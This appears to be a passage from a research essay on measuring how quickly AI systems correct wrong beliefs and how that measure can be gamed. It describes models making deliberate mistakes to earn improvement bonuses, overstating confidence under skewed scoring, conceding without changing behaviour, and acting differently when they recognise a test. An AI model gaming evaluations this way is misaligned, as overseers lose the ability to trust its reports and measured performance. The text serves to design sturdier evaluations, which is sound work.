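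Scores with this property are called strictly proper. Many natural-looking scores lack it. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute error, |p − o|, as an example. Under that score, the same system's expected error is 0.42 if it reports 70% but only 0.30 if it reports 100%, so it can improve its expected score by overstating its confidence.

Over a whole conversation, the expected total is the sum of these terms:

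expected total = sum over probes of [(pₜ − qₜ)² + qₜ(1 − qₜ)]

If the answer at one probe has no effect on later evidence or later probes, it changes only its own term in the score, so a system scores best by stating its honest credence every time. Smoothing a revision to look steady, as some weather forecasters do, worsens the score, and so does exaggerating one to look responsive. The same formula gives the penalty for slow updating if q stands for the credence the evidence supports, because each probe at which the system lags adds the squared gap between its answer and q.

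The proof holds only if the questions are chosen without regard to whether the system's first answers were right. If all of those answers were wrong, the best strategy is to retract every one.

Even on a fair set of questions, the sum mixes the accuracy of a system's first answers with how well it corrects them, as the forecasting tournament's daily scores did. In the table, the system that follows the evidence received 41 of its 42 penalty points before any evidence arrived. A better-informed system that got 90 of the 100 questions right, again with 90% credence, and then never revised its beliefs would get a better total of 18. An evaluator should therefore publish the scores before and after the evidence separately.

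How much each moment counts is also a choice, which depends on how soon someone acts on the answers. Any weights keep honesty optimal if the evaluator fixes them beforehand, but weights that depend on the outcome don't. Suppose errors count w times as much when the claim turns out true. The score-minimizing answer is then

p = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 2, a system that is 50% sure does best by saying 67%. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that people who forecast events with no fixed date have a similar incentive to overstate. They get their reward sooner if the event occurs early, which most people prefer, so they gain by overstating the chance of an early event. Data from a forecasting tournament on Metaculus gave strong evidence that forecasters do this.

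A latency test creates a similar problem if the conversation stops as soon as the system drops its claim. Suppose the system is 70% sure, five probes remain and no more evidence is coming. Answering honestly gives a total expected penalty of 5 × 0.21 = 1.05. Answering 49% once gives an expected penalty of about 0.25 and ends the test. Running every conversation to the same length removes this incentive to drop the claim early.

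Scoring rules also assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the AI does better by forecasting 90% than 60%. They prove that when forecasts can influence outcomes in this way, the best-scoring forecast is usually not accurate.

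A chatbot can influence what evidence it receives if a soothing reply makes the user stop arguing before presenting the strongest evidence. An agent can do so if it can choose its next task. An evaluator can prevent this by sending the same messages whatever the system replies, but this rules out simulated users who adapt to each reply, like those in SPINE.

### Easy errors, quickly fixed

The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) reports that after New York State published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals began avoiding severely ill patients, which improved their figures without improving care. A system can similarly improve its latency by making more mistakes that one hint will fix. This is the selection problem again, but here the system or its developer does the selecting.

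A reward for improvement invites it. Kumar and colleagues gave each of two attempts 1 point if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then added a bonus to the second:

total reward = first + second + α × (second − first)

Two right answers earn 2 points, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so a model can score higher by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. Abbasloo and Cheng used α = 10 when they reproduced the method, so a mistake and its correction earned 11 points.

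The original results show little sign that the models exploited this. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on math. On programming, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of about two problems. A penalty for drifting from the original model's answers may have helped prevent exploitation.

Abbasloo and Cheng, however, write that the exploit "has been observed in this codebase", though they don't say how often. Under their final reward, a wrong first answer followed by a right one can earn at most 2.4 points, the same as two right answers, so a model gains nothing by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. They also checked that first-answer accuracy hadn't fallen. It averaged 55.6% across nine benchmarks for the trained Qwen model and 53.3% for the original.

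The easiest guard is to publish first-answer accuracy next to latency. A stronger one is to plant the same errors in every system, but a thorough test also needs the system's own errors, because skill at fixing planted errors may not carry over to them. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro on pairs of wrong and right programs, and it then repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, compared with 47.3% before fine-tuning. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points between the first and second attempts, whereas the original model's had risen by 3.0.

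### Concessions, familiar wording and hidden reasoning

A system can say "You're right, Ben Cole runs the company" and then address the letter to Ana Ruiz. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found mismatches of this general kind by decoding agents' beliefs about their situation and comparing their actions with the ones those beliefs favored. On the study's scale, the gap was 0.467 before the agents reasoned and 0.268 afterwards, though reasoning also left the decoded beliefs less certain.

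These results don't show a system conceding in order to score well, but whatever the cause, the evaluator can guard against it by following the concession with a task that depends on the new belief, without mentioning the correction. A strict standard for what counts as revision also helps when judging written reasoning. *TuringSpace* gives a model no credit for reasoning out the right alternative if the model only listed it as an untested option, or found it but rejected it because of the wrong belief.

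A system could also learn to recognize how test corrections are worded. If nearly every training message that begins with "Correction:" is sound, a model that revises whenever it sees that word will receive almost as much reward as one that checks the evidence. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this mechanism in a deliberately simple simulation, where a trait that did not affect the reward still spread because it tended to accompany rewarded actions. This remains a possibility for corrections, though the models that dropped a well-supported candidate after a message beginning "Withdraw" may have been reacting to the word.

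To test whether a model has learned to respond to the wording of corrections rather than their content, the evaluator can put both sound and unsound content into familiar and unfamiliar wording. A model that responds to the wording will accept unsound messages that are worded like corrections and resist sound ones that aren't.

Keeping the test questions secret gives limited protection against gaming. Truong and Koyejo prove that a fixed, published test gives a developer no reason to improve on anything outside it, while random draws from a wide pool can reward broad improvement. But when the test is repeated, developers gradually learn which kinds of question the evaluator favors. Truong and Koyejo propose continually shifting the test towards the kinds it has neglected, so that what developers have learned goes out of date.

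Measuring speed in turns ignores how much hidden reasoning each turn contains. A system that corrects itself in one turn after writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning scores better than one that takes three turns of 500 tokens each, although the second used less than a tenth of the reasoning. *Reason to Play* (2026) found that the length of DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning varied during a game. It was long at the start of each attempt and whenever something new happened, and short during routine play.

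A developer can game a measure that counts turns by raising the model's reasoning limit for the test and lowering it for customers. Running the test at the limit customers get, and reporting tokens as well as turns, would expose this. A long turn alone isn't evidence of gaming, because it is sensible for a model to reason more after a surprise.

### When the system recognizes the test

A system that can tell a latency test from an ordinary conversation could correct itself promptly in the test but resist correction in the conversation. The ability to tell the difference is well established. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple readout on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the readout would pick out the test prompt from a pair of one test and one ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time.

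Evidence that recognizing a test changes behavior is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which only 5 of 25 models differed by more than 1% in how far they complied with requests when they had reason to think they were being observed. It also cites a 2026 finding that models' written remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

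*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. None of these studies measured whether such recognition makes a model correct itself faster, so this way of gaming the latency measure is only a possibility, though some related findings are worrying.

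One check is to flag the conversations in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, then recalculate the result without them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) did this for 15 models. In 11 of them, fewer than 5% of the conversations in any condition were flagged, and excluding the flagged ones barely changed the main comparison.

That check can't catch a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a model that researchers trained to add labels to its code only during tests. The labels show when the model is acting on that recognition, even if its reasoning never mentions it. Ordinary models don't add such labels, so an evaluator has to compare behavior instead. The evaluator can present the same evidence in an obvious test and in a realistic task, and a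 shorter latency in the obvious test would be a warning. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a tool for measuring how well models recognize evaluations, accepts new tests, so an evaluator could also check how recognizable a latency test is before relying on it.

### Training on the measure

BeliefTrack's large reductions in failures showed that training can work, so developers will want to train on a latency measure. But it will be hard to tell whether the model has learned to check evidence or to produce what the grader rewards.

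Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a general way to tell these apart. They took two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training, and trained one on documents stating that graders reward finishing the task and the other on documents stating that graders reward honesty. Then they gave both a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader as training went on.

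The same design would work for correction latency. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward quick concessions, and the other that they reward firmness. If the two copies then needed very different amounts of evidence to drop the same belief, the model's latency would depend on its beliefs about what graders reward. The results would need some caution, because models in Højmark and colleagues' transcripts sometimes recognized the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

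A rising reward doesn't prove progress either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The drop was visible only on questions kept out of training. The reward had given credit for good-looking behavior separately from right answers, and the guide recommends crediting the behavior only when the answer is right.

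A training reward for low latency could give a bonus for speed only when the system ends on the right answer. This isn't enough by itself, because a system that always changes its answer would still get the bonus on every sound challenge. The training set also needs cases where a correct belief is challenged, with a penalty for abandoning it. Abbasloo and Cheng's reward equally penalizes giving up a right answer and rejecting a correct challenge.

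In their experiments, a third to a half of the improvement also seems to come from the model getting used to the format of being challenged. When they trained Qwen3-8B against challenges that didn't depend on the answer being challenged, the model could learn little about judging arguments. Its final accuracy on nine benchmarks still rose by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the full method.

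The remainder held up fairly well. When Gemini-3.8-flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 wrote the challenges, and every version of a model started from the same first answer, the fully trained versions beat the originals by 6.2 to 14.1 points. They also kept their lead over three rounds of challenge. But in the main tests, the model still had to give a verdict on the challenge before its final answer, as it had in training. Also, every reward came from questions whose answers a program can check.

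A more convincing test would change the task, the wording and the probe together. For example, a model trained on logic puzzles could read a long email thread in which the third message implicitly contradicts the first, and then have to book the right room without being asked for a verdict. If its latency is still shorter than the untrained model's, and it doesn't change the booking after an equally long thread with no contradiction, it has probably learned something about responding to evidence.

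### What a latency report should disclose

*A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), which covers belief revision in connected robots, counts premature revisions, failures to revise, malformed answers and badly calibrated probabilities separately. Reports of correction latency should keep them apart too, and should disclose:

- the exact model, the date, its tools and its reasoning limit;
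- how the questions were chosen, whether the wrong beliefs were natural or planted, and the system's first-answer accuracy and starting credences;
- the evidence, its order and strength, and the reference updater;
- the probe's wording, the threshold, how long a change had to last and the length of the test;
- the share of wrong beliefs corrected at each step, with censored cases included, in both turns and tokens;
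- the share of right beliefs dropped, the results of empty challenges, and the Brier scores before and after the evidence;
- whether the developer trained on similar tests, and how the system did with new tasks, new wording and behavioral probes;
- how often the system seemed to recognize the test, and the results without those cases.
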